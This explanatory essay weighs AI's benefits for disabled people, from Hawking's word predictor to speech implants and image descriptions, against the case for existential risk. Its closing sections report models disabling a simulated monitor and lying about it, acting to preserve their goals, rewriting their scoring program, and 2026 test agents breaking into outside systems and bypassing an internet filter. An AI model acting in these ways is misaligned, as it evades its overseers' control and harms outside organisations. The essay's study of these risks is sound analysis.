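# AI's benefits for disabled and vulnerable people, and the existential risk from the same technology

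## What did Stephen Hawking say about AI, and what question does it raise?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally takes human intelligence, such as predicting words, recognising objects or planning a series of steps. Some disabled and seriously ill people rely on it to speak and write. Many researchers also fear that far more capable AI could kill everyone, or damage humanity so badly that it never recovers. The British physicist Stephen Hawking spoke of both the benefit and the risk in a single answer to the BBC, which published the interview on 2 December 2014. He answered through a computer that used a simple form of AI to guess his next word.

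That computer was the reason the subject came up. Hawking had just helped to launch a new speech system in London. His interviewer, the technology correspondent Rory Cellan-Jones, explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he had asked about AI because machine-learning specialists at the British firm SwiftKey had worked on the upgrade. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software picks up patterns from examples.)

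### The speech system

Hawking had a motor neurone disease related to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Such diseases progressively take away voluntary movement, including speech and swallowing. Doctors diagnosed him in 1963, when he was 21, and gave him two years to live, according to *Artificial intelligence could spell end of human race*, a newspaper report preserved by News Sniffer. He could not speak after 1985, and by 2014 he was almost entirely paralysed and wrote with one muscle in his right cheek.

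Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World* describes how Hawking spoke through a computer. A cursor moved continuously over the text on his screen. When he twitched his cheek, an infrared sensor on his glasses detected the change in light and the cursor stopped, selecting whatever it had reached. He built each sentence character by character, then sent it to a voice synthesiser. As the disease advanced, he slowed to about one word a minute, and in late 2011 he asked the chipmaker Intel for help, according to Scientific American's *Intel Breakthroughs May Help Stephen Hawking Communicate*.

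Intel's engineers worked with Hawking for three years. He did not want to learn a wholly new system, so they ruled out eye tracking and brain-signal readers, kept the cheek sensor and his familiar synthetic voice, and changed the software. New menus let him open, save or edit a document with a single selection, and some tasks that had taken as many as 15 steps now took five or fewer. The engineers also added a word predictor from SwiftKey, whose keyboard app already predicted words on phones.

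A word predictor ranks the words most likely to follow what the writer has already written, and it works better when it has learned from that writer's own text. The Next Web's *Professor Stephen Hawking’s speedy new Intel speech system is built on SwiftKey* (2014) quotes SwiftKey's Joe Osborne, who said his team built a custom language model from Hawking's emails, books and speech transcripts. Griffin (2014), in *Stephen Hawking's new phone-inspired speech kit doubles his typing speed*, adds that the team also used unpublished papers, and that the software could adapt to whatever talk or book Hawking was working on. A researcher at DePaul University, writing in The Conversation after Hawking's death in 2018, gives the example of "black hole". When Hawking chose "the", the system offered "black", and when he chose "black", it offered "hole". Those two selections saved him from entering nine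 letters, each of which would have required him to wait for the cursor and twitch his cheek.

Intel (2014) reported that Hawking now typed fewer than 20% of his characters, wrote twice as fast and did common tasks ten times faster. Opening a document took about ten seconds instead of three or four minutes. These figures come from the companies that built the product, and Osborne presented the doubling to VentureBeat as an estimate. They are still believable, partly because the absolute gain is small, from one word a minute to two. Typing a fifth as many characters only doubled his speed, presumably because he also had to wait for each suggested word and twitch to select it. Hill (2016), in *£1 million project aims to help people with complex disabilities enjoy conversation*, still gave two words a minute as the low end for people with disabilities like Hawking's, and noted how difficult that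 makes talking face to face. Hawking called the upgrade life-changing. He said he had been finding it very hard to go on communicating, and could now write lectures and papers and talk to his family more easily.

Few people with motor neurone disease have the support Hawking had. Intel's *Stephen Hawking* records that a company team studied his habits for years and that an engineer flew from the United States to hand over a customised computer. Intel promised to release the software free of charge and pointed to more than three million people worldwide with motor neurone disease or quadriplegia, but that figure does not show how many went on to use it. The toolkit has continued since Hawking's death, and Intel's *Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT)* describes a later version that can take brain signals as input.

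### The warning and the replies

Hawking said that "the primitive forms of artificial intelligence we already have, have proved very useful", but he feared that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The warning became famous enough that Snopes, a fact-checking site, confirmed in 2023 that he had said it.

The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports his short argument for the warning. He used "full" AI to mean something that could match or surpass humans. Such a system would be able to redesign itself, and each improvement would help it make the next one sooner. Humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up, and the machines would supersede them. As it stands, the argument gives a reason to think that people would lose a contest with such machines, but it doesn't explain why there would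 be one.

Hawking's other writings partly fill this gap. In October 2016 he said that AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours. His last book, published after his death and quoted in The Washington Times (2018), attributes the danger to competence rather than malice, since a system that is very good at pursuing an aim we do not share could do great harm. Assessing this argument against current evidence is a large, separate subject. In 2014 Hawking presented the danger as a possibility, without giving a date or a probability.

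Rollo Carpenter, who created the chat program Cleverbot, was less gloomy than Hawking. He told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it could solve many of the world's problems. But he expected full AI within a few decades, and he admitted that nobody could know whether it would help us without limit, ignore us or destroy us. He and Hawking seem to have disagreed mostly about how likely these outcomes were, not about whether they were possible.

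Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, helped build the system that prompted the question. He told the BBC that people in his field should welcome Hawking's intervention, and compared it with earlier debates over atomic power and nanotechnology. He also thought full AI was very distant. He said the field had been over-optimistic from Alan Turing onwards, and that claims that full AI was imminent deserved "a big pinch of salt". Ingram counted Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, among many academics with a less pessimistic outlook.

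Medlock's point about timing doesn't refute Hawking's claim, because Hawking had set no date. Someone can believe that the machines are far off and still think the danger is grave. An academic who replied to the interview in The Conversation gave the example of Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, who wrote in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not in prospect, but that the dangers were very serious and the machines would arrive suddenly when they did come. Medlock was also speaking in 2014, years before chatbots that can write essays and computer code, so his estimate of how far off such machines were carries little weight now.

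### "The best, or the worst thing"

Hawking already saw both promise and danger in AI months before the interview. In May 2014, he and three other scientists, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* that humanity faced potentially the best or worst thing in its history. Their hopes included an end to war, disease and poverty, and their near-term fears included military weapons that choose their own targets. They argued that AI's effect depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

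Hawking gave the best-known version of his views on AI in a speech on 19 October 2016, at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* contains the transcript. Hawking saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and inferred that computers could in theory equal human intelligence and then exceed it. He said the benefits might include eradicating disease and poverty and repairing some of the damage that industry has done to nature. The dangers he described included autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", economic disruption, and an AI with a hostile will. He said the rise of powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which.

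Detrick (2017) reported in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill* that Hawking said much the same in Lisbon a year later. A Computerworld headline summarized Hawking's view as AI either infinitely helping humanity or destroying it. Carpenter, the optimist, had told the BBC very nearly the same thing.

### Some terms

Hawking worked with two categories, "primitive" and "full". They were good enough for an interview, but a finer vocabulary helps with what follows.

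An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, which includes any risk of mass death or civilisation-scale damage. The end of the human race would be existential. Autonomous weapons and oppression, which Hawking listed in 2016, might be catastrophic without being existential, and neither requires full AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that act against their interests.

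A specialised model is an AI system trained for one kind of task, such as Hawking's word predictor. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, and the large language models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A frontier model can also be an agent. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is roughly what Hawking expected full AI to turn itself into. Frontier models don't fit well into his categories of primitive and full AI, because they are not primitive and people dispute how close they are to full AI.

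Assistive technology is any product that helps a disabled, ill or frail person do something they otherwise could not do, or could do only with difficulty. "Vulnerable people" here means people who are disabled, seriously ill, frail (mostly old people) or isolated. These groups overlap. Hawking was both disabled and seriously ill, and someone who produces two words a minute can be isolated even among friends. Calling people vulnerable does not imply that they are helpless or cannot judge risks for themselves. They have a stake in both the benefits of AI and its existential risk, since they would die in an extinction like everyone else.

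### Three questions in one

People who ask whether the benefits and the existential risk can coexist may be asking whether both of Hawking's claims can be true at once, whether we can have the benefits without the risk, or whether a single policy or public message can give both due weight.

Both claims can be true at once. One is about what simple systems had already done by 2014, and the other is about what a very different system might do later. Even if they were about the same machine, they would not contradict each other, just as a drug can relieve someone's pain for years and then destroy their liver. So anyone who wants to reject the pair has to show either that the tools do not help much or that the danger is not real. Hawking's answer shows that the two beliefs are consistent, but not that either is correct.

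Hawking's remarks point in different directions on whether we can have the benefits without the risk. In the interview, the benefit comes from a word predictor and the danger from full AI, so a world that stopped at word predictors would keep the benefit and avoid the danger. In the Cambridge speech, the hopes and the fears both depend on "success in creating AI", which might be the biggest event in the history of civilisation and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Stopping early would then mean giving up the benefits too. The DePaul researcher in The Conversation reads Hawking as believing that AI well short of the superhuman could help to eradicate war, poverty and disease. If that reading is right, it would be easier to have the benefits without the risk. But neither the May 2014 article nor the speech specifies how advanced the AI would have to be, and Hawking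 asked for research rather than offering a method for avoiding the risks.

Hawking's own case illustrates a further complication, that techniques spread beyond their original uses. Lama Nachman, who led the project at Intel, said at the launch that technology for disabled people is often a proving ground for the technology of the future. The word predictor moved in the opposite direction, from phone keyboards to Hawking's wheelchair. Large language models also learn by predicting the next word, on a far larger scale.

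Giving the benefits and the risk due weight requires knowing how likely the catastrophe is, how much good the tools do, and how to trade one against the other. Hawking supplied none of this, though he did acknowledge a trade-off on another subject. In the same interview, according to the BBC, he said the difficulty with terrorists' use of the internet was to counter the threat without giving up freedom and privacy. On AI, the closest he came was the hope, in the May article, of "reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". That is a good aim, but it does not tell anyone what to do when the two conflict.

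Suppose a government is considering delaying a new general-purpose model. The model would describe the world to blind people better than anything they now have, but some experts give it a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Supporters and opponents of the delay could both quote Hawking. Public messages have a similar problem, since a headline has room for about one of his two sentences. His own circumstances are a poor guide to this case, because his word predictor did not need full AI and a ban on it would not have affected his writing. A blind person who depends on a general-purpose model may have much more to lose.

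## What does AI do for disabled, ill and isolated people, and how good is the evidence?

Hawking wrote about two words a minute with the system Intel built for him in 2014. Twelve years later, a man with ALS talks to his family at 56 words a minute through electrodes in his brain. AI plainly does some disabled people a lot of good, but the evidence is uneven. Researchers have measured speech implants closely, though in very few people. Image descriptions, captions and chatbots have far more users, but their own reports are easier to find than measurements.

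### Restored speech

Someone who can no longer speak needs a way to produce words quickly and a voice to say them in. Voice cloning supplies only the voice: a speech synthesiser is trained on old recordings of the person, such as home videos or voicemails, and then uses a copy of their voice to read out whatever they type.

Max Lemmens, who runs the voice company ElevenLabs' Canadian business, told a Toronto conference that the firm had helped more than 11,000 people regain their voices from old recordings, according to the technology news site BetaKit. This is the company's own count, and it does not show how closely the copies resemble the original voices, how many people still use them, or whether those people talk to others more than before. Lemmens contrasted cloned voices with what he called the "Stephen Hawking effect", a robotic voice that isn't really the person's own. Hawking might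 have disagreed that his synthetic voice wasn't his own, since he kept it when Intel rebuilt the software around it.

In people with ALS, the brain can keep sending commands for speech after the muscles have stopped responding. A brain–computer interface (BCI) reads those commands directly and turns them into words. Casey Harrell, whom the research papers call T15, was 45 when he joined a BCI trial in 2023. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how his system works. Surgeons placed four small grids, with 256 electrodes in all, in the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to say something, the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 sounds of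 American English. Language models, far more powerful than Hawking's word predictor, then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sentence that best fits those sounds. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser can read them out in a cloned voice, trained to match the one he had before his illness.

Before the operation, Harrell communicated at 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, or 6.8 when people who had learned to understand his remaining speech interpreted for him. Over nearly two years with the implant, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced about 183,000 sentences and kept a full-time job. For the first nine months, a researcher had to be there whenever he used it. Once the trial's rules allowed his carers to connect the equipment, his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. This is good evidence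 that the device is useful, perhaps better than any satisfaction score, because he freely chose it over other ways to communicate.

The decoder's reported accuracy depends on how it was measured. When Harrell repeated sentences shown on a screen, the best version of the decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In his own conversation, he rated only 53.3% of sentences as correct straight away. He corrected another 12.9% himself, rated 26.1% as mostly correct and marked almost 8% as wrong. His sentences averaged about eleven words. If errors fell at random, 99.2% accuracy per word would make roughly nine in ten such sentences perfect. On the same assumption, the 53.3% he reported corresponds to about 94% accuracy per word.

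Several things could account for the difference. Harrell marked strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and he often ran several sentences together. He also switched from voicing his words to mouthing them silently, which was faster and less tiring but lowered accuracy to 96.5% even in the prompted tests. The best decoder was only available from day 600. But his "mostly correct" category was generous, and included "very decision because you will see so many jokes". Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy was lower in conversation than in the tests. They also list practical limits: wires pass through his skin, trained carers need about 20 minutes a day to set the system up, and the computers are too bulky for him to take out of the house.

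Harrell may also be an unusually good subject. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports a test in which he and two other people only imagined saying sentences drawn from a 50-word vocabulary. The decoder got 14% of his words wrong, against 24% and 33% for the others. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rates for Harrell and one of the others ranged from 26% to 54%. These figures suggest that the next patient may not match his results, though they don't predict how well the others would do with a system like his, because decoding imagined speech is harder than decoding attempted speech.

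Even so, the field has advanced. A review, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, reports that two older implants decoded 62 and 78 words a minute but got about one word in four wrong. Tech Explorist's *New brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with thoughts* describes a trial of a slower but more accurate approach, in which two paralysed people typed by trying to move their fingers over an imaginary keyboard. The faster of the two reached 22 words a minute with an error rate of 1.6%, about the same as that of people without a disability.

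Companies have begun their own trials, and each has so far reported results from only one person. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong from a vocabulary of 125,000. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that the company has not published a peer-reviewed paper or explained what kind of task the participant did. The kind of task matters a great deal, given the gap between Harrell's prompted and free speech. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people, and its main measure is the number of harmful events in the first year, not the quality of the speech.

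Paradromics, a rival firm, has a device with no wires through the skin. Its first participant, a woman in her sixties with severely impaired speech, chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. The company's announcement quotes sentences that the device decoded perfectly, but a few examples chosen by the manufacturer don't show how often the device makes mistakes. The trial will include up to ten people, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice. A brain implant figures out what she wants*.

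Very few people have these implants. WBHM's *Click, speak, move* puts the total at "dozens of people", counting experimental brain implants of every kind, including those that only move a cursor. But the benefit to each person can be very large. An earlier paper on Harrell's implant, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, notes that the loss of communication often decides whether people with advanced ALS accept or refuse the care that keeps them alive. A speech implant might therefore affect how long some patients live, as well as their quality of life. "I want desperately to not be unique or special," Harrell said in TNW's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, because that would mean either that he was cured or that doctors could prescribe the device to everyone like him.

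### Descriptions of pictures and surroundings

Blind people have long had software that reads printed text aloud. A general-purpose model that accepts images can also describe a photograph and answer questions about it, by converting the photograph into numbers that it processes together with words. Someone can photograph a letter, a tin of food or a street, and ask which bill is overdue or whether the shop is open. The descriptions are fluent, which can make mistakes hard to notice. If part of the picture is blurred or out of frame, the model may fill the gap with what usually appears in such pictures.

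Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, asked 1,735 American adults about this and many other uses of AI, in a survey for the American Foundation for the Blind, a US charity. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 did not. They answered between July and October 2025. Everyone in the sample already used AI at least occasionally, 84% had jobs and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, so the survey missed people who had tried AI and given up, or who could never afford it. It included 368 blind or low-vision people but only 31 with a speech disability and nine with an intellectual disability. It also defined AI broadly enough to cover Siri and word prediction, so Hawking's 2014 system would have counted. These are some of the main differences between the two groups:

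| | Disabled | Not disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to describe images | 44% | 26% |
| Have used AI captions | 43% | 39% |
| Use AI image descriptions at work | 32% | 13% |
| Use AI captions at work | 25% | 14% |
| Have tried AI for therapy | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| Met an access barrier while learning to use AI | 10% | 4% |
| Had other trouble with an automated job test or interview, among those who took one | 15.4% | 4.9% |
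| Had a healthcare denial in the past two years | 27.7% | 10.8% |

About 54% of people who used image descriptions called them mostly accurate, 28% somewhat accurate and 7.5% extremely accurate. Disabled users were more satisfied than others, with 56% choosing "mostly accurate" compared with 46% of others. With captions, disabled users were the less satisfied group. Silverman and colleagues take this to mean that disabled people catch errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. That is plausible, because a garbled caption often makes no sense, while someone who can't see a photograph has little to check its description against. But the survey can't rule out that the two groups used different apps to describe different things.

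In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind published the views of a panel of 32 experts. They agreed that AI can sound confident even when it describes an image wrongly, which makes it hard for a blind user to know when to trust it. They added that a blind person who asks a model to create a picture cannot independently check the result.

In the 2025 survey, 91 disabled and 15 nondisabled people said that a wrong description had hurt them or made their lives harder. That is about 19% of the disabled people who used descriptions and 9% of the others, presumably because disabled people rely on them for more important things. One person used AI to complete tax forms and would have made serious errors if a human had not checked them. Another photographed a tube of ointment, asked for the directions, and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user noticed the mistake only because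 the instruction made no sense for an ointment. A wrong dose for a bottle of tablets would have been much harder to spot.

These figures record impressions and remembered harms, and blind users can't report mistakes they never noticed, so the figures can't give an error rate. Measuring one requires comparing a large number of descriptions with the pictures themselves, ideally pictures that blind people took during an ordinary day.

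The survey does show why many blind people want the tools anyway. Their usual alternative is to let another person read their private letters. Of the blind and low-vision respondents who used image descriptions, 60% would rather use AI than a human reader for sensitive material if the app did not save or share the images, but only 16% would if the images went to a technology company. These users want privacy as well as descriptions, so a tool that runs entirely on their own phone is worth more to them than an equally accurate one that sends their images elsewhere.

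### Captions, dictation and reading

Captioning software turns speech into text by estimating which speech sounds a recording contains and then which words best explain them, much as Harrell's decoder does with signals from his brain. Matthew Willsey, the surgeon who placed the Paradromics implant, likewise compares decoding speech from the brain to dictating a message to a phone. Speech recognition helps deaf people follow conversations and lets people who can't use a keyboard dictate instead.

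Caption users in the survey were a little less impressed than those who used image descriptions. About 53% called captions mostly accurate and 42% somewhat accurate. Seventy-two disabled people described a caption error that had harmed them. One person got the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony, and another saw captions that included a racist slur a colleague had never said. The sample included only 88 deaf or hard-of-hearing people, so most of the disabled people who used captions could hear, and a survey of deaf people alone might give different results.

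Voice control is very useful to blind people, but it often fails to understand people whose speech differs from the average. Among people who used voice assistants, 82% of blind people dictated messages, compared with 54% of sighted people. Some respondents with speech disabilities, some deaf people and people with strong accents had to keep repeating themselves or change the way they talked. One person who stutters said the system treats a long pause as the end of a request. These failures are especially serious for people who have no other way to operate a phone.

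Help with reading and writing is harder to assess. Software can read a page aloud to a dyslexic student, put it in simpler words, summarise it or correct their spelling. Among respondents who had used AI while taking a course, 61% said it made learning easier and 12% said it did not. One disabled student, who has trouble focusing, valued a tutor that "never tires of helping explain something to me", which is a real advantage because people do get impatient with slow learners. But these responses don't show whether students learned more. A summary may help a dyslexic student reach ideas they couldn't get from the printed page, or it may deprive them of practice they need. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to test students both with the tool and without it.

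Of those who used AI in their jobs, 56% said it made the work easier and 44% said it made it harder, with no major difference between disabled and nondisabled people.

### Chatbots for company and therapy

A companion chatbot is a language model that plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant, and usually remembers earlier conversations. It is always available and keeps replying however long or repetitive the conversation gets, which could mean a lot to someone who is housebound. It might also make their isolation worse if it replaces time with friends rather than time alone. A study that measures people's mood straight after a chat can't show which it replaced. A good trial would follow people for weeks or months, compare them with similar people who have no chatbot, and record how often they see others and how they cope when the chatbot is taken away.

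Silverman and colleagues also asked about using AI as a therapist, which around 140 of their respondents had tried. Some used specialised services and others confided in a general-purpose chatbot. Their most common reason was constant availability (32%), followed by anonymity (21%) and lower cost (17%). One person with physical and mental disabilities called it "liberating" to feel less judged. Among people who had also seen a human therapist, 43% found the AI less helpful, 29% found it more helpful and 14% saw no difference.

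The chatbots seem to do slightly worse than human therapists here, but this may be the wrong comparison. Twenty-seven per cent of those who tried AI therapy had never seen a human therapist, and someone who can't afford one is choosing between a chatbot and nothing. But people who like a chatbot are not always better off for using it, especially if they like it because it agrees with them.

Four respondents reported harms to safety, including a chatbot suggesting dieting to someone with an eating disorder, and replies that supported delusions or suicidal thinking. The bot asked another person, who had been venting about chronic illness and disability, whether they had heard of "the death positivity movement". Four is a small number, but a survey can't include anyone who died. Bereaved families in the United States have sued chatbot companies, alleging that the companies' products contributed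 to suicides. Causation is hard to establish, because people who are already suicidal may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Still, the possibility is serious enough that nobody should recommend these products to isolated or mentally ill people merely because many users enjoy them.

### Hiring tests, care denials and people far from the average

Disabled people chose the tools described so far. But employers and insurers also use AI on disabled people, who often have no say in it and may not know about it. In the survey, 42% of recent job applicants had taken an automated test or interview. One blind applicant was sternly warned not to have any other program open, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another applicant had to film their face from many angles, but couldn't hold a phone or turn their head to the right. A third had to reason about pictures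 they couldn't see, and got help from ChatGPT, which kept changing its answer about what the pictures showed.

Only twenty-one disabled applicants and three others reported such trouble in the survey, and not all the tests used AI. The survey doesn't show how many disabled people missed out on a job because of a test. Still, the reports show that an automated process can block a qualified person for reasons unrelated to the job, and that a human interviewer could have fixed the problem quickly.

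Denials of healthcare are even harder to interpret. Disabled respondents were almost three times as likely to report one, and 47% of those who did suspected that AI was involved. But disabled people need more care, and more unusual care, so human reviewers would probably refuse them more often too. Patients also can't see how an insurer reached its decision. The 2025 expert panel was still strongly concerned, arguing that an algorithm designed to economise on care, and trained mostly on typical patients, would tend to flag people with atypical needs.

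Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, makes a more general version of this argument. BetaKit reports her saying that AI chooses "the average, the middle, the majority", and that many of its decisions about disabled people are therefore wrong from the start. The tools can "work the worst" for those who need them most. This could happen because a system trained to make as few errors as possible across a whole population is penalized very little for failing rare cases. It can be 99% accurate overall and still fail one person in a hundred every time. Collecting more data about disabled people in general isn't enough, because they differ so much from one another. For example, recordings of people who stutter won't much help a system recognize slurred speech.

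Treviranus's argument is strong where the system has to interpret the disabled person, as in speech recognition, hiring and insurance. It is weaker where the system interprets something ordinary on that person's behalf. A street scene is much the same whoever asks for a description, although a blind person's photograph of it may be badly framed. Harrell's case also shows that a statistical system can serve someone very far from the average if it learns from that individual. His decoder trained on his own brain signals and kept adjusting to them as he used it. Treviranus proposes something similar, AI that runs on a person's own device and adapts to their data. So she seems to object less to statistics as such than to systems that learn from everybody and then treat each person as typical.

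She also warned of "almost digital eugenics", in which society is no longer comfortable with human difference. That is a much larger claim than the one about error rates. It needs evidence about how attitudes change, and she gave none in her Toronto remarks.

### The "enabling dilemma"

Even a tool that works well might leave disabled people worse off in some respects. *Enabling Dilemma of AI for Disabled Individuals*, by Naraghi, Nierling and Wölfel, examines how AI affects disabled people's autonomy, meaning their capacity to decide, plan and act towards their own goals. They argue that disability often coincides with poverty, racism or insecure immigration status, and that in combination these can cancel or even reverse a tool's benefit. They also argue that if nondisabled people gain more from AI, expectations rise, and disabled people may lose ground relative to others even while their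 own abilities improve.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers, based mainly in Karlsruhe, analysed 48 online documents from advocacy groups, companies, news outlets and public bodies, and one person did the coding. They did not interview disabled people or measure what happened to anyone. Their method is good at exposing assumptions. For instance, several of the documents promise that robots or smart homes will let disabled people live independently, but don't address who can pay for the technology. The method can't show that discrimination reverses the effect of AI, or how often. One document warns that security systems may mistake assistive devices for weapons, but the warning isn't evidence that this has happened.

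An effect of AI counts as a reversal only if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without AI. The case of the blind applicant who had to switch off a screen reader comes close, because the screen reader let them use a computer alone and the automated test took that independence away. But disability was enough to produce this effect without a second form of discrimination.

Relative position does matter, but more in some areas of life than in others. Jobs are competitive, so if AI speeds up disabled and nondisabled employees equally, and employers raise their targets to match, the disabled employees may be no more secure than before. Conversation is different. Harrell's implant correctly decoded his request to turn on the air conditioning because he was getting hot, and being able to ask for that is just as valuable to him however much AI other people have.

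### Scale, cost and access

Weighing these benefits against a risk requires knowing how many people gain and by how much. For speech implants, there are good figures on how much a few people have gained, but none yet on how the average patient would do. Many people use image descriptions and captions, but when they say a tool is helpful, it is hard to work out how much their health or independence has improved. It would be a mistake to combine the number of people who use captions with the gains from implants and assume that millions benefit as much as Harrell has.

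Many patients will be unable to afford a brain implant for some time. Paradromics's early planning estimate is $150,000 to $250,000 per device, and Willsey hopes that insurers will pay most of it, News India Times reports. In a country where the average income is $3,000 a year, the lower figure would equal fifty years' income for the device alone, and a patient would still need a neurosurgeon and a team of engineers. Harrell also depends on carers who are willing to connect his equipment every day. His decoder relies on the sounds of American English and an English vocabulary, so speakers of other languages would need their own versions.

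An app on a phone is far cheaper and spreads much faster, so it is more likely to bring large benefits to poor countries. But it requires a suitable phone, often an internet connection, and a model that handles the user's language well. The American survey can't be used to estimate how many disabled people have all of these, because everyone in it already used AI and lived in one of the world's richest countries. Even there, some respondents said that courses on how to use AI cost too much.

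## How strong is the case that AI could cause a catastrophe?

The danger Hawking described weighs against benefits such as restored voices and described photographs only if it is more than negligible. In his interview, he did not explain why machines and people would come into conflict. Researchers have since offered a fuller argument, and experiments now provide evidence about parts of it. Many of these researchers also worry that someone will deliberately use AI to kill huge numbers of people, especially with a biological weapon.

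### How people could lose control

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument for loss of control before testing the objections to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, name three conditions for it: an AI system must have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity. Together these give an argument with five premises:

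1. Developers build AI that can carry out long plans and outwit people who try to stop it.
2. At least one such system pursues a goal that nobody intended.
3. Pursuing that goal leads the system to resist correction and gather resources.
4. The system has, or can obtain, enough access to computers, money or people to act.
5. People fail to stop it, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

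The second premise rests on how hard it is to say exactly what we want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, then found he could not eat. Developers have a similar problem because they train a model by rewarding behaviour that only roughly matches what they want.

The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. An AI could therefore resist being shut down simply because a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. If AI could repeatedly improve itself, as Hawking suggested, the first premise would come true sooner, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

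### What experiments show

There is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, at least in simple forms. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

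Evidence that models resist correction is harder to interpret. When researchers told some models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. But an instruction like that encourages such behaviour. Another study put 16 leading models in a crisis where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. Some committed the act, perhaps because they had something like a drive to survive, or perhaps because they were completing the story the researchers had set up.

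Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of this kind for evidence of eight properties that would make loss of control more likely, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy oneself to other computers. Three of the researchers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered enough of the property, and had results that would apply outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability.

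No study that Uuk and colleagues assessed scored well on whether its results would apply in the real world, but the results are still worrying. In one study, models that had practised simple forms of cheating sometimes went on to rewrite the program that scored them, though nobody had trained them to do that. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. Uuk and colleagues could not establish whether models would do this without the artificial practice.

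Their sample probably favours alarming results, because they chose studies partly for their influence, and a study that finds nothing rarely becomes influential. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Given both facts, one might have expected a stronger verdict than "weakly plausible". However, the models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier.

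Uuk and colleagues also found that the evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about themselves and their circumstances. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise when they are taking a test. These findings partly concern different things, since a model can recognise a familiar test with little knowledge of itself. If models do recognise tests, their good behaviour in them is less reassuring, and their bad behaviour might be less alarming if they treat the scenario as fiction.

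Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the ability to defeat human control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but relies on Bengio and colleagues, so it does not provide independent support.

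Their evidence stopped in December 2025, and agents have improved since. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. That is a large advance, but a system that fails at half of such tasks would struggle to run a secret campaign lasting months, in which one mistake could expose it.

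### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

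Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), reported that Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations because people had set up cybersecurity tests incorrectly. In September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

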